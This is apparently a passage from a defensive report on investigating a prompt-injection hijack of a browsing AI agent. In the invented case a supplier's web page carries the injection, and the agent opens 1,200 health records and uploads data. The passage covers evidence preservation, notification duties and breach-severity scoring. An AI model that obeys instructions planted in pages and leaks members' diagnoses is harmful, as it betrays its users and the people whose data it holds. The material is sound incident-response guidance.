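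Providers can also destroy evidence when they delete data or retire a product. According to Magic Mirror Security's summary of OpenAI's policies, Atlas deleted raw page content immediately after summarising it and kept the summaries for up to seven days. OpenAI removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August 2026 and warned in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that browsing history might not transfer to another browser. An investigation of an Atlas hijack that starts now may depend on whatever local files the user kept.

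### The order of work

The insurer should first stop the agent, on every computer if other employees may have read the same page. Anthropic says that a company's account owner controls whether the Claude in Chrome extension is available, for example. The security team should disconnect the handler's computer from the network and photograph or copy what is on the screen before closing anything, because a work log in a tab may disappear when the tab is closed. If the agent managed its logs as OpenClaw does, restarting it on Tuesday could also delete Monday's logs.

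Next, the team ends the handler's sessions on the claims system's server and on every other service that was open in the browser. Closing the browser is not enough, because a server may still accept a copied cookie. The team also revokes any permissions the agent granted to outside applications, since these can remain valid after a password change. It then signs the agent's own account out on other devices.

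The team next preserves evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. It copies the browser profile and the agent's files, exports the provider's transcript, and suspends automatic deletion of the network and access logs. It should ask the provider to preserve anything the insurer cannot export. It also needs to note differences between the systems' clocks, because a two-minute error could make the agent appear to open the claims system before it read the supplier's page.

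The team can then look for the hostile content by working backwards from the agent's first action that was unrelated to comparing suppliers. It should open the supplier's page on an isolated computer with no signed-in accounts, and should not use another agent to read it. The attacker may have removed the injection by Tuesday, or the site may show it only to certain visitors. In either case, the text the agent captured on Monday is better evidence than the current page.

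The team needs to establish separately what the agent read and what it sent. In the invented incident, the access log lists the records the agent opened, but the network log shows only the size of the upload. At 50 characters per member, an upload of about 60 kilobytes would be consistent with the loss of every record. An upload of 6 kilobytes would suggest that about 120 records were lost, unless the page had compressed the data or the agent had used a second channel. The team therefore has to check every connection the computer made during the period, including its DNS lookups.

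Finally, the team checks the agent's memory, scheduled tasks and browser extensions for instructions that could restart the attack in a later session. On OpenClaw, for example, clearing the memory files would leave a scheduled task in place. The team should save a copy before deleting anything.

### Keeping logs without copying every record

The logs most useful for explaining the theft would also contain the stolen diagnoses, so copying the logs for investigators would create another copy of the diagnoses. Recording how employees type and move the mouse would help distinguish their actions from those of their agents, but it would also let the insurer monitor its staff closely all day.

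The insurer can reduce this problem by logging references instead of contents. For each action, it could store the time, the claim number, the types of data on the page, the destination and the amount sent. It could also store a keyed hash of any outgoing text, which is a short code computed from the text and a secret key. Investigators could then compute the code for a suspected set of records and check whether it matched. An ordinary hash would be less safe, because someone who obtained the log could guess names and diagnoses until one produced the same code.

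This approach has drawbacks, since a hash matches only if the investigators reproduce the text exactly, and a log without page contents would not contain the injection. The insurer could therefore keep full captures for a short period and extend it only when it suspects an incident. The period would have to be longer than the insurer usually takes to notice a leak. In the invented case, 24 hours would have been too short because confirmation took almost 30 hours.

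### Deciding whether to notify with incomplete evidence

The insurer may have to notify regulators before it finishes any of this work. The GDPR lets it notify in stages, and guidelines from the EDPB (2023) let a controller report afterwards that no breach occurred, with no penalty for the mistaken notice.

Suppose the insurer had the access log and the transcript but no network log. It would know that an outsider's instructions had caused the agent to open 1,200 records, but not whether any had left its systems. Unauthorised access is enough for a breach under the GDPR, so the safer course would be to notify the AEPD and describe the transfer as unconfirmed. The case for notifying is even stronger under HIPAA, which presumes a breach, because a missing log makes that presumption harder to overcome.

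If the insurer instead found the injection in the transcript and a complete access log with no records opened, it could reasonably conclude that the attack had failed, although it would still need to check the other services that were open in the handler's browser. If the log were missing, the insurer could not rule out that records had been opened.

### ENISA's formula

To decide how serious a breach is for the people affected, an organisation can use ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013). Experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities developed it with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The formula is

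*SE* = *DPC* × *EI* + *CB*,

where *SE* is severity, *DPC* is the data processing context, *EI* is the ease of identification and *CB* is the circumstances of the breach.

| Term | Scale |
|---|---|
| *DPC* | Starts at 1 for simple data such as contact details, 2 for behavioural data, 3 for financial data and 4 for sensitive data such as health |
| *EI* | 0.25 negligible, 0.5 limited, 0.75 significant, 1 maximum |
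| *CB* | The sum of up to 0.5 each for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus 0.5 for malicious intent |

The organisation can raise or lower *DPC* within the range of 1 to 4 if it explains why. For example, ENISA gives a score of 1 to a record that someone had a general blood test, 3 to a record that they were tested for a particular disease, and 4 to the results. A list of customers' names normally scores 1, but it scores 3 if it comes from a pharmacy specialising in diabetes.

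Multiplying by *EI* reduces the score when the data are hard to connect to a person. *CB* can only increase it. A score below 2 is low, 2 to just under 3 is medium, 3 to just under 4 is high, and 4 or more is very high. At the high level, people may face serious difficulties such as losing a job, and at the very high level the consequences may be irreversible.

### The score for the invented incident

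The stolen diagnoses are sensitive data, so *DPC* is 4. Loss of confidentiality adds 0.5 to *CB* because an attacker can read the diagnoses and pass them to any number of people. The theft was deliberate, which adds another 0.5. The agent didn't change or delete anything, so *CB* stays at 1. The result then depends on how easily somebody could identify the members.

ENISA scores a full name alone at 0.25 if many people in the country share it and at 0.5 if few do. Where several scores apply, the organisation uses the highest. Spanish full names normally include two surnames, so many of the 600 members in Spain probably have names that few others share. The organisation therefore uses 0.5, which gives a total of 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, at the bottom of the high level. The table shows how other findings would change the score.

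| What the investigation finds | Calculation | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only names that many people share | 4 × 0.25 + 1 | 2 | Medium |
| Some names that few people share | 4 × 0.5 + 1 | 3 | High |
| Such names, and the attacker knows the member's small city | 4 × 0.75 + 1 | 4 | Very high |
| Names with dates of birth and email addresses | 4 × 1 + 1 | 5 | Very high |
| Some names that few people share, but no evidence that the records left | 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 | 2.5 | Medium |

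The last row shows a weakness in the method. ENISA adds nothing for confidentiality when data were at risk but there is no evidence of illegal processing, so an insurer with poor logs could score the same theft lower than one with good logs. Calculating the score with and without the suspected transfer, and reporting the range, would be more cautious.

The number of victims does not change the score either. A breach affecting more than 100 people receives a flag, so stealing 101 diagnoses produces the same result as stealing 1,200. Diagnoses of a broken wrist and of an HIV infection also both start at a score of 4, although the insurer could argue for lowering the score for the wrist.

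The score alone does not determine whether the insurer must inform its members, because the formula estimates the possible harm, while the duty to inform under Article 34 of the GDPR also depends on how likely that harm is. ENISA left it to the authorities to set the threshold for notifying people. It published the method as a working document more than four years before the GDPR applied. Van Eecke, in a presentation for the law firm DLA Piper, treats the score as a starting point for discussion.

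Organisations also need to say which version of the formula they used. A method published by the ICO adapts ENISA's formula by adding all three terms, which would give the invented incident a score of 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. This version can give a score above 4 even to data that are almost impossible to link to anyone, so ENISA's thresholds do not apply to its scores.

### Scores for vulnerabilities and agents

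Security teams are more used to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or an action by the user, and how much it could affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. It does not reflect how many people's data a particular company holds or whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Scorers can also disagree widely. For example, two databases rated the same Browser Use flaw 9.3 and 4.0.

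A CVSS score helps the insurer decide how urgently to install a fix. The score would be the same whether a company's agent leaked 1,200 diagnoses or a document with no sensitive data. The invented incident might not have a CVSS score, since there may be no specific flaw to list and repair.

OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents. *Decoding the Future of AI Security* (Huang) explains that it supplements CVSS with factors such as an agent's autonomy and whether its goals can be manipulated. The project released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Companies can already try it, but version 1.0 appears not to have come out by early December.

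OWASP intends the scores to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. An agent that can act in every open session without approval should score worse than one that only summarises a page, even if both contain the same flaw. The insurer could use the score to decide whether its other employees should keep their agents, but it would still need to assess the stolen records before deciding what to tell the 1,200 members.
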